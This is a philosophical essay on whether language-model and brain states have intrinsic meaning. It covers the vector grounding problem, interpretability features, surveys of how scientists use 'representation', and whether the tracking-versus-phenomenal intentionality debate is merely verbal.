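Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some states of language models are about things in the world whether or not anybody interprets them. They start from a puzzle that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. In it, someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to a dog or a tree. The same puzzle seems to arise for language models, which work with vectors (lists of numbers), because each vector leads only to more vectors.

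Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its answers may look sensible, but it doesn't know that the word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

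Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that language models can have "intrinsic meaning", which is meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. This is not the same as original intentionality. They think a spoken sentence has intrinsic meaning, although it gets that meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Their view of some examples is roughly this:

| | Does its meaning depend on an outside interpreter? | Does it get its content from other states that have content? |
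|---|---|---|
| Edge cells | No | No |
| A spoken sentence | No | Yes |
| A language model's state about uranium | No | Yes |
| A word that ants happen to trace in sand | Yes | It has no content except what a reader supplies |

So a moderate phenomenal intentionality theorist could agree that the model's state has intrinsic meaning in this sense, and add that the meaning ultimately comes from people's experiences. They would still disagree about the edge cells, and about whether meaning could exist in a world where nobody had ever felt anything.

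Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions from existing theories of content. To be about something in the world, an internal state must carry information about it, and evolution or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The system must also use the information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about uranium partly because of what uranium does, so the texts carry information about it, and a model trained on them can carry this information too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and know about it only from what others have said or written.

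### How training could supply a function

Companies usually train a chatbot's model in two stages before releasing it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In post-training, people may compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the answers they prefer.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and often answers "Sydney", because texts about Australia mention Sydney so much. Judges who care about accuracy prefer "Canberra". Training then strengthens the influence of any internal state that carries information about where the government sits, and weakens the influence of states that only reflect how often a city is mentioned. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the first kind of state has acquired the function of tracking a fact about the world. A state with this function can still be wrong, as can states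 with such functions in animals.

But judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. Suppose they are right about 950 of 1,000 questions. A state that tracked the facts would lead to the preferred answer 950 times, while a state that tracked what people like the judges believe would do so 1,000 times. So perhaps training gives the model's states the function of tracking the judges' beliefs. The same problem arises over whether the frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about determinate content as misguided when we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. They could also point out that the judges' beliefs are part of the world outside the text, so the model's states would be about more than patterns in language on either reading.

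Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive after pre-training, and that it would be odd if post-training, a fairly marginal procedure, made the difference between having and lacking intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate questions, since many simple animals have meaningful states and a complex system could produce impressive results without them.

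Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough for a model's internal states to be about something. Suppose a model receives lists of instructions such as "turn over coin 3" and has to predict which of ten coins are showing heads. There are 100 billion billion possible lists of 20 instructions, so it can't memorise them all. But the coins can lie in only 1,024 ways, and the model can do the task by tracking the ten coins. Training therefore favours states that track the coins. They think something like this happened with Othello-GPT and the squares of its board. They expect it only in limited areas, since most texts do not follow such strict rules.

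### The lucky network

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network version of Swampman, a model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. They say its states are not about anything, though even brief further training could begin to change this.

Both networks would give the same answers to the same questions and the same results in every probe, ablation and steering experiment. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks whether language models could be just as successful without being grounded in the world. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's own view, this network would be just as successful without that grounding.

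They can reply that the trained network answers "Canberra" because training favoured states that carried the right information, while the lucky network is right by coincidence. This seems to explain where the weights came from. But an interpretability researcher who wants to know how the network produces its answer would describe the same steps in both networks, so it is less clear that she needs to call the trained network's state meaningful.

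Phenomenal intentionality theorists who think that Swampman would have Davidson's experiences would probably say that either both networks have original intentionality or neither does.

Wojciech Kryszak raised a different objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post, that their conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also adjust simple controllers, such as those that hold an oven at a set temperature, until the controllers' internal states guide them successfully. If a history of successful adjustment is enough for intrinsic meaning, these controllers seem to qualify. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't think intrinsic meaning requires understanding, knowledge or consciousness. They say that cells in the visual cortex can represent edges without understanding them, and suggest that the same is true of language models.

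This comparison helps phenomenal intentionality theorists as much as it helps their opponents. If information and function are enough to make the edge state in the woman's brain about an edge, they may also be enough for the bridge feature. But if they aren't enough in her brain, it is hard to see why they would be enough in a network.

### Does a network need a body?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that giving a language model a camera or a robot arm is neither necessary nor sufficient for its internal states to be about anything. Linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog connects one internal state with another, and we can still ask what makes the second state about dogs. They say much the same about linking words to other words, to a database or to what another speaker has in mind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link between a representation and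 its object is the one that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

Their examples show what they think matters instead:

- **CLIP** learned to match images with captions. They doubt that its states are about the things in the pictures, because its training rewarded only correct matches.
- **SayCan** used a language model to split spoken instructions into steps that a robot could carry out. Nobody retrained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about.
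- **RT-2** learned to turn images and instructions into movements that achieved goals. This probably did give its states new functions, since the training favoured those that helped the robot to act successfully.

In their blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which has the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics as a more recent system of the third type.

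It isn't obvious that CLIP should be treated so differently from Othello-GPT. A photograph and the caption "a brown dog" belong together because somebody photographed a brown dog. Keeping track of dogs seems a good way to match pictures with captions, just as keeping track of the board is a good way to predict moves.

The comparison with people who have never seen uranium also has a gap. *Vector Grounding?* (2023) discusses a similar comparison with blind people, who learn about the visible world from what sighted people tell them. But a blind woman who hears that a bridge is red already knows what bridges are like from walking across them. Some of her words connect with the world only through other people, but this does not show that all of them could. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their blog post that a language model's complete dependence on people is a substantial difference.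 They can still say that the model is connected to the bridge, though only through people.

### What AI researchers mean by "representation"

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster are more sceptical about comparing networks with brains. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Poth and Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the concepts in cognitive science and in the philosophy of scientific models. The differences concern content, the ability to misrepresent, and use.

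An engineer may call a whole list of 4,000 activations "the representation" of a photograph without meaning that it has any particular content. She may say that one representation is worse than another because it leads to less accurate predictions, not because it is false. She may also take the list out of one network and use it to train another, in which case the engineer, not the network, is using the representation. Williams and colleagues also note that researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activations a representation.

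This may be compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view. Even if engineers have a looser concept of representation than cognitive scientists, some of the states engineers study could still satisfy the stricter one. To refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, one would have to show that no state in a network has a function it can fail to perform. It would not be enough to show that engineers don't have functions in mind when they say "representation".

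### When a feature fires for the wrong bridge

Feature labels are a good place to test whether a network can be wrong. If the feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" also fires for a passage about a red suspension bridge in Lisbon, either the feature misrepresents the Lisbon bridge or the label is wrong.

We could measure how well the label predicts the feature's activity. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 passages, 100 are about the Golden Gate Bridge and 25 are about the bridge in Lisbon. The feature fires for 90 of the first group, 20 of the second and 10 of the rest.

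| Label | Passages that fit the label | Share of these for which the feature fires | Share of firings that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden Gate Bridge" | 100 | 90% | 75% |
| "Red suspension bridge" | 125 | 88% | 92% |

The second label correctly predicts whether the feature will fire for 975 of the 1,000 passages, compared with 960 for the first. These totals can be misleading because the feature fires for only 120 passages, so predicting that it never fires would be correct for 880.

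We could not tell what the feature represents even if its label scored perfectly. We could always write a longer label that listed every passage for which the feature fired, but then, as with "fly or pellet" for the frog's cell, no firing would count as an error. Prediction is a reasonable test of whether a label is useful. But if the feature sometimes misrepresents, the label that gives its content should sometimes predict its firing wrongly.

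*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the disjunction problem for the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues. Researchers can compare two models by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Larger models seem to match more closely, even when one processes text and the other processes images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality.

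Landau and Keren reply that agreement between models does not settle what either model represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, much of the agreement disappeared, although some agreement on a smaller scale remained.

Landau and Keren would advise looking at how the rest of the network uses the bridge feature to decide what it represents. If its firing for the Lisbon passage makes the network write that the bridge is in California, and training worked to reduce such errors, we have a reason to call the firing a mistake. If the network instead describes the towers and the red paint correctly, "red suspension bridge" is a better account of the feature's content.

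Researchers can in principle repeat a network's training and check when the feature starts to help, which biologists can't do with the evolution of frogs. If the feature began to reduce errors on passages about San Francisco long before it had any effect on passages about other bridges, this would support the original label on a theory like Millikan's.

Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent real things or only the way words occur together. A model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might have the function of tracking texts in which words like "fog" and "toll" are likely to come next, rather than the bridge itself. In a novel that moves the bridge to Paris, the feature would then fire correctly if those words followed, wherever the real bridge was.

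A phenomenal intentionality theorist who thinks the network has no experience can accept all this research, just as she can accept the findings about the frog. But unless the feature has derived content, she will deny that its firing was false.

### Which whole does a feature belong to?

The edge state is subpersonal because it belongs to part of a person. It isn't obvious what plays the role of the person for a feature, but there are at least three candidates.

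Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write as a sea captain from 1840 who believes that whales are fish. The captain says that a whale is a fish, while a probe of the network detects the information that whales are mammals. What is believed here seems to depend on whether we mean the captain or the network.

Suppose a company connects the same network to a calendar and a file of notes so that it can arrange meetings. The network retains nothing from one task to the next, but the notes list a meeting at three o'clock. If anything believes that the meeting is at three, it seems to be the whole arrangement and not the network alone. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a case belongs to the basic model, the state of the whole system at a moment, a part that makes plans, or a process that uses tools over a longer period. They suggest that different parts may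 get their contents in different ways.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that we should interpret AI systems by their propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as that the meeting is at three, with an attitude to it, such as believing or wanting it. We can't tell which attitude is present from a feature labelled "meeting at three". The system might believe that the meeting is at three, want to move it to three or be writing a story in which it is at three. To find out, we need to know how the state affects what the system does, so we have to specify which system we mean.

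*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* similarly uses both internal representations and dispositions to act as criteria for whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. By this standard the captain is a poor candidate for having them, since he acts only in the text the network produces and disappears when the user changes the subject.

As Sprevak and Fallon explain, philosophers who think representations are real usually attribute them one at a time, so whether a system has one is largely independent of whether it has another. Nicholas Shea argues that this changes if the system is an agent, because an agent's representations have to be coherent in some sense and it needs a way of keeping them coherent.

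Suppose the notes list a meeting at three, and a new email gives the time as four. If the meeting arranger detects the conflict, checks with the sender and corrects its notes, it meets Shea's condition fairly well, at least for meetings. The network by itself may not meet it, because it can continue both a text by an astronomer and a text by someone who thinks the earth is flat, and predicting text doesn't require it to reconcile them. So the deployed system may be a better candidate for having beliefs than the network inside it, although researchers usually find features in the network.

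None of this shows that the arranger has experiences. An office with careful filing clerks also keeps its records consistent, and few people think the office feels anything beyond what the clerks feel. Someone who accepts the phenomenal intentionality theory needs to find a subject of experience, which might not be the agent. If the network had experiences but the arranger as a whole did not, following Shea's condition would lead us to look for original intentionality in the wrong place.

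### Representing one's own states

A state that represents the bridge is first-order, while one that represents the system as representing the bridge is higher-order. Sprevak and Fallon report that Patrick Butlin finds some initial evidence that language models have higher-order representations, though he thinks it isn't conclusive. Such states might help explain how language models can describe and predict their own behaviour.

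A network can produce true sentences about itself without tracking its own states. It may say that it is bad at long multiplication because it was trained on texts that describe language models that way, without keeping track of how any particular calculation is going. Steering does not easily settle the matter either. If researchers add the bridge feature to the activations and ask the model what it is "thinking about", it may answer "a bridge" only because the feature makes the word "bridge" more probable. Better evidence would be a state that is active when the network represents the bridge and inactive when the text mentions the bridge but the network fails to register it.

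Some philosophers think that a mental state is conscious when its subject has a suitable representation of being in that state. If they are right, higher-order representations might be evidence that a network has experience. But phenomenal intentionality theorists can't easily use this evidence. They explain representation in terms of consciousness, so explaining consciousness in terms of representation would be circular. They could avoid the circle by saying that the higher-order state only has to track the first-order one. But then tracking would produce consciousness, and through it aboutness, which is close to what tracking theorists believe.

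In related research on access, Gurnee and colleagues reported in July 2026 that language models have representations they can put into words, and that these show signatures of a global workspace. Some scientists use the idea of a global workspace, a central exchange for information, to explain consciousness in people.

If researchers removed one state from a network and it could no longer name a particular bridge, plan a route across it or write a poem about it, this would be good evidence that the information in that state had been widely available, which is roughly what Block means by access consciousness. It would not by itself show that the state felt like anything. The network's verbal reports would also be weaker evidence of experience than a person's, because a network trained on people's descriptions of their experiences may produce similar descriptions whether or not it has any.

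We need a theory to infer feeling from access, and most of the evidence for it will come from what people report, as with hidden experiences. Even if wide availability always goes with feeling in a human brain, something else about brains might also be necessary. Someone who thinks consciousness is just wide availability will reasonably regard a network with wide availability as a candidate for experience. On her view, the phenomenal intentionality theorist's conditional might no longer count against the network. But this would help only the states that reached the workspace. A bridge feature that never reached it would be in much the same position as the woman's edge cells.

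## Is the dispute only about the word representation?

A tracking theorist says that the response of the woman's edge cells is about the rim of her cup, and Mendelovici says that it isn't. But they agree that the cells track edges, that later stages of vision use the response, and that the woman feels nothing when the cells fire. They would probably also make the same predictions about any experiment on the cells. So they may disagree only about what to call the response.

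Even if their dispute about the edge state is only about the word "representation", their other disagreements may not all be, since they also give different accounts of the woman's conscious experience of the cup.

### The man and the squirrel

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people have distinguished the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

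Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He suggests a test, which is roughly this:

1. Stop using the word and its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for something that the parties still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is something, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is nothing, it was, unless the parties have simply run out of words.

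Suppose two people argue about whether free will is compatible with determinism. If they stop using the term "free will", they may find that they still disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible in a deterministic world. Another pair might agree about that and everything else that matters to them. So a dispute over the same sentence can be real for some people and only verbal for others.

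The exception in the last step is for words such as "conscious". Two people could agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If we barred "conscious", "experience" and "feel", they could no longer state their disagreement, but Chalmers doesn't think this would show that it was verbal. He calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks they are rare.

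### The edge state without the words

To apply the test, we have to avoid "representation", "intentionality" and "about", along with similar terms such as "content" and "stands for". Mendelovici and a tracking theorist can still both say that the edge state tracks edges and guides later processing, but doesn't make an edge appear to anybody. If they insist that they still disagree about whether the state is *really* about the edge, the answer doesn't seem to affect anything else.

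Some other people disagree with Mendelovici about more than a word:

| View of the edge state | What is left of the disagreement with Mendelovici |
|---|---|
| It is about the edge because it tracks edges and has the right role. | Nothing about the edge state |
| It is about the edge because it has a feeling that the woman never notices. | Whether the state feels like anything |
| It borrows its content from what an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. | Perhaps nothing, if she agrees about what the interpreter would ascribe |
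| It is only a relay, so it doesn't represent anything. | How later stages use the cells' responses, if they disagree about that |

The question about hidden feeling may be impossible to answer, but it isn't verbal.

### How researchers use the word

People can sometimes settle a verbal dispute by finding out what the word means in their community. If scientists all used "represents" in one sense, philosophers could follow them. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tried to find out how researchers use the word by asking them to apply it rather than define it. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised the survey online. The analysis excluded some of the 736 people who completed the survey, such as those who gave the same answer throughout.

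The participants were mainly psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They read about brain activity in someone looking at pictures of faces or houses, then rated their agreement with six descriptions of the activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions implied aboutness: that the activity represented the picture, was about it or identified it. Two were causal: that the brain responded to the picture or processed it. The sixth was that the activity carried information about the picture.

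The psychologists and neuroscientists tended to accept the causal descriptions and the one about information. On the other three descriptions, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Most individual answers were also near the middle, so the participants weren't split into two opposed camps. Yet a very large majority of them said that cognition involves representations.

Favela and Machery ran four studies in this format. In the first three, they varied the description of the brain activity to see what would make people more willing to call it a representation.

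| Question | What participants read | Result for "represents" among scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Does scale matter? | The activity was in one neuron, or in a whole brain area. | No effect found |
| Does selectivity matter? | The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses. | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces. The effect for neuroscientists was not significant. |
| Does use matter? | The activity merely correlated with faces, or also contributed to a wider network. | No effect found |
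| Can the activity be mistaken? | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house. | On average, they declined to say that it misrepresented the house. |

These results give Mendelovici some support. She thinks scientists don't need to attribute aboutness to early vision, and the scientists in the study didn't confidently attribute it to the activity they read about. But they didn't confidently call the activity a representation either, although her view allows that. Whether the rest of the system used the activity made no difference to their answers, even though philosophers as different as Ramsey and Rupert think such use matters a great deal.

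We shouldn't rely too heavily on averages from short descriptions. A scientist who neither agrees nor disagrees may be unsure what "represents" means, or may want to know more about the brain area. Someone who doesn't call one response to a house an error may think it was only noise. Favela and Machery think the pattern across the four studies suggests the concept is imprecise, but they acknowledge that participants may instead have thought these particular responses were not representations.

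### Is the ambiguity a fault?

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), Favela and Machery wrote that researchers seem to use the concept of representation in "unclear and confused ways". In the published paper they are more cautious, and don't choose between improving the concept and eliminating it. They accept that scientists can make progress without defining their terms, as biologists did with "gene", but they worry that some arguments can't be resolved without a clearer concept. For example, when people think about the meaning of a word, brain areas that control movement sometimes become active. Some researchers regard this activity as part of how the brain represents the meaning, and others as a side effect.

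Richmond (2023), in a commentary that shares the study's title, replies that it is premature to conclude that the concept has no legitimate role in brain science merely because it doesn't sort brain activity into two clear classes. The published paper draws a weaker conclusion than that, but his reply is still relevant to anyone who wants to eliminate the concept. His example of the computer on the beach illustrates how the concept could be useful even if it doesn't classify things clearly.

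Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, objects to calling the widespread use of the word "representation" "mainstream representationalism" when nobody is sure what theory they are committing themselves to. Hipólito (2024), in *Representation Crisis*, thinks the notion of representation is central to cognitive science because it lets us compare different theories, not because everyone agrees about it.

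In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa go further and treat the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress, not a defect. Suppose one laboratory finds that some cells respond to edges, and another investigates whether later processing uses that response. If both call the response a representation, they can work on the same cells before anyone knows which finding matters more. A strict definition might make one laboratory's work look irrelevant too early.

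This is a good defence of scientists' use of the word, but it makes the word less useful as evidence in philosophy. If "represents" can mean anything from a correlation to something much more demanding, vision scientists' use of it for edge cells doesn't show that they attribute aboutness to those cells. NeuroBriefs (2026), a neuroscience blog, reports that Stephan Pohl, Wei Ji Ma, Ned Block and others have since published a framework intended to help neuroscientists agree on what they mean. Agreement would make scientists easier to understand, but it would not establish whether the edge state has anything in common with a conscious thought.

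### Questions that might survive

If the dispute is about more than the word "representation", we should be able to state the remaining disagreement without using the barred words. There are at least four candidates for this disagreement.

The question of determinacy is whether anything singles out an edge, rather than a sudden change of brightness, as the condition that the edge state has to match. Suppose both sides agree about what the cells respond to, how they evolved and how later processing uses them, and suppose none of this singles out one condition. If one side then says that the state has indeterminate content and the other says that it has no content, their disagreement looks verbal. Part of the disagreement between Millikan and Neander about the frog also looks verbal, since they could agree about its whole history and still disagree about which of its responses are mistakes.

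When the dispute concerns conscious thought, it is about more than the word "representation". Horgan and Tienson think that something about how it feels to think of rabbits makes the thought about rabbits rather than rabbit parts. Others deny that there is any such feeling, or that it could determine what the thought is about. They disagree about what conscious thinking is like and what it can do, and would still disagree if they all used "representation" in the same way.

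Are tracking something and having it appear in experience the same kind of thing? Jewellers sell two similar-looking minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as jade, but a chemist can't assume that what she learns about one is true of the other. If tracking and conscious presentation are one kind, whatever fixes what the edge state tracks should also help to explain what appears to the woman when she sees the cup. The mismatch between colour experience and reflected light suggests that it may not.

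The dispute is partly about the word, because people may disagree about how similar two things must be to count as one kind. Davies already allows for several kinds of aboutness. But our choice of words doesn't determine whether discoveries about tracking also apply to experience.

Suppose that G.Y., the patient with blindsight, sees nothing in his blind field, but some unconscious state makes his guesses right about 70 per cent of the time. Does that state give him a reason to believe that a light is there? Chalmers discusses a similar dispute about when a belief is justified. Some philosophers require evidence available to the believer, while others require only a method that tends to produce true beliefs. Both sides might agree that G.Y. has a fairly reliable method and no evidence available to him, in which case they may differ only about the word "justified".

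They could still disagree about what G.Y. *ought* to believe before anyone tells him how well he is doing. Chalmers suggests that this "ought" may be bedrock, like "conscious". But if G.Y. has no reason to believe there is a light, this may be because the information isn't available to him, not because it isn't felt. His case also tells us little about the edge state, since the woman's reason for believing there is a cup is that she sees it.

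**Explanation.** The question that most clearly survives is whether tracking explains how anything appears to anyone in experience. It contains none of the barred words, and both sides care about the answer. We could no longer ask it if we also barred "appears" and "experience", but Chalmers would expect that of a question about consciousness.

### From two concepts to two properties

Kriegel imagines a brain in a vat whose experience, he thinks, represents both an apple and S1, the state of the machine. If representation were only one property, he argues, one of these descriptions would have to be false, because S1 is not an apple. So objective and subjective representation are presumably two properties.

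This step is not conclusive. One woman can be the mother of both Ann and Ben, and someone might similarly claim that one experience represents both S1 and an apple by the same relation. Kriegel's other cases, in which tracking and presentation seem to come apart, make this less plausible. In any case, he accepts that a good enough theory could show that there is only one property. He sets out what such a theory would have to do by listing three claims that can't all be true:

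1. There is subjective representation.
2. It is something over and above objective representation.
3. A theory of objective representation explains everything about mental representation.

An eliminativist about subjective representation rejects the first claim. Kriegel finds this implausible, because we can't properly describe the brain in the vat without mentioning what appears to it. The eliminativist could admit that an apple appears to the brain but deny that this is representation "in the philosophically relevant sense". Kriegel says this "smacks of a verbal issue", and Chalmers's test supports him, since both sides would then accept that the apple appears.

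The move is also risky for tracking theorists. Philosophers often say that a state has intentionality if it can be directed at something that doesn't exist, and at the morning star without being directed at the evening star. The brain's experience seems to meet both conditions. But a state arguably can't track something that doesn't exist, and whatever tracks the morning star also tracks the evening star. If these conditions determine what the word applies to, it may not apply to tracking.

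A tracking theorist can more plausibly reject the second claim and try to explain how things appear in terms of tracking. Kriegel considers some ways to do this:

- Perhaps both his brain and its duplicate in the vat track the same activity in a part of the brain that relays visual signals. But it is an apple that appears to them, not a relay, and we would need to know how tracking one thing makes another appear.
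- Perhaps something appears to a person when she tracks it and can tell by introspection that she does. But the brain in the vat has never tracked an apple.
- Perhaps the brain has a second state that tracks the first one *as* an apple tracker. Kriegel finds this more promising, but the brain has presumably never had an apple tracker from which the second state could have learned what to track.

None of this shows that an explanation is impossible, and Kriegel says he is open to one. He objects that the familiar tracking theories don't include one.

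Someone who rejects the third claim instead, and treats tracking and presentation as separate, must also explain how the two are connected. When the woman sees her cup accurately, her experience tracks the same cup that appears to her. Kriegel thinks this can hardly be an accident. A tracking theorist who could explain presentation could easily explain the match. Someone who separates the two properties needs a further account, but it need not be dualist, because presentation could be a physical property of the brain without being a kind of tracking.

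### What are we pointing at?

"The edge state has intentionality" is either a surprising discovery or an obvious truth, depending on how the word "intentionality" gets its meaning. In *Naturalizing intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget distinguish two ways of introducing the word. Mendelovici uses it for whatever she notices in her own thoughts and experiences, much as someone might point at some green stones and use "jade" for whatever they are made of. Jerry Fodor instead used it for whatever beliefs and desires must have to explain behaviour. The edge state could have intentionality in Fodor's sense even if nobody could notice anything like it in themselves.

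So when Mendelovici denies that the edge state has intentionality and a follower of Fodor affirms it, both may be right, because they may mean different things by "intentionality". But they could also mean the same thing even though they introduce the word differently, just as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Fodor wrote that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else", meaning something that physics or another science could describe without mentioning aboutness. If he had in mind the same thing that Mendelovici notices in her own thoughts, then she is wrong about its nature. Choosing a definition would not settle whether it is the same thing.

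Robert Cummins avoids the problem by looking for a notion of intentionality that is suitable only for cognitive science. Millikan says that she is investigating what meaning really is, not analysing the concept. Chalmers thinks she would do better to say, similarly to Cummins, that she doesn't care what meaning is, only what her notion of meaning can explain. She could then ignore Swampman, even if the intuition that he means something by his words is correct. But she would also have to give up any claim to have explained what Mendelovici is pointing at.

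### Has there been progress?

In *Facing up to the hard problem of intentionality* (2023), Mendelovici and Bourget argued that naturalistic theories have made little progress in explaining intentionality. They want such a theory to show that what it appeals to is enough for intentionality, and to make correct predictions about the cases it covers.

Piccinini disagrees in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*. He doesn't regard the first requirement as a real problem, since whatever explains intentionality is automatically sufficient for it. He also thinks there has been progress on other things a theory should explain, such as how people deliberately think about things that don't exist. On his account, the brain can recombine its representations and track how far the result departs from its background simulation of the world. For example, a child could combine representations of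 pigs and flight to imagine a flying pig without mistaking it for something real.

Mendelovici replied in the comments on Piccinini's post. She agreed that what explains intentionality must be enough for it, but said that we still have to show that a proposed theory explains what we notice in ordinary thoughts and experiences. She calls this the "hard" problem of aboutness. Explaining the representations that scientists posit is one of the "easy" problems, and she agreed with Piccinini that some naturalistic theory is the best way to solve it. ("Easy" is relative: another commenter, Jonathan Edwards, said that neuroscientists can't tell whether one of these representations involves a million neurons or just one.)

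Piccinini answered that he too is interested in the hard problem. He had already accepted that a full explanation of conscious intentionality must involve consciousness, but he thought it unfair to limit the problem to conscious experience and then dismiss progress on everything else. He said that conscious and unconscious states share some features, including that both can be directed at things that are false or don't exist.

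Part of this disagreement is verbal. If "intentionality" means the ability to be directed at things that don't exist, a good account of how the brain produces the flying pig is progress in explaining intentionality. If the word means what Mendelovici notices in her own thoughts, the account is progress only if it also helps explain how a flying pig comes to be before the child's mind. The claim Mendelovici regards as substantive is that the "representation-like" features of conscious and unconscious states are the same.

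Mendelovici said that conscious states differ in kind from unconscious ones, "and not just because" they are conscious. Piccinini later said that he needed to learn more about what else conscious states are supposed to have. Her claim seems puzzling at first, since her own theory identifies intentional states with felt ones, but she can say that something already appears in a felt state, so having a bluish experience just is something seeming blue. If Piccinini accepts this, they can stop arguing about the edge state and ask whether tracking, or anything else in the brain, explains why something seems blue to the woman.
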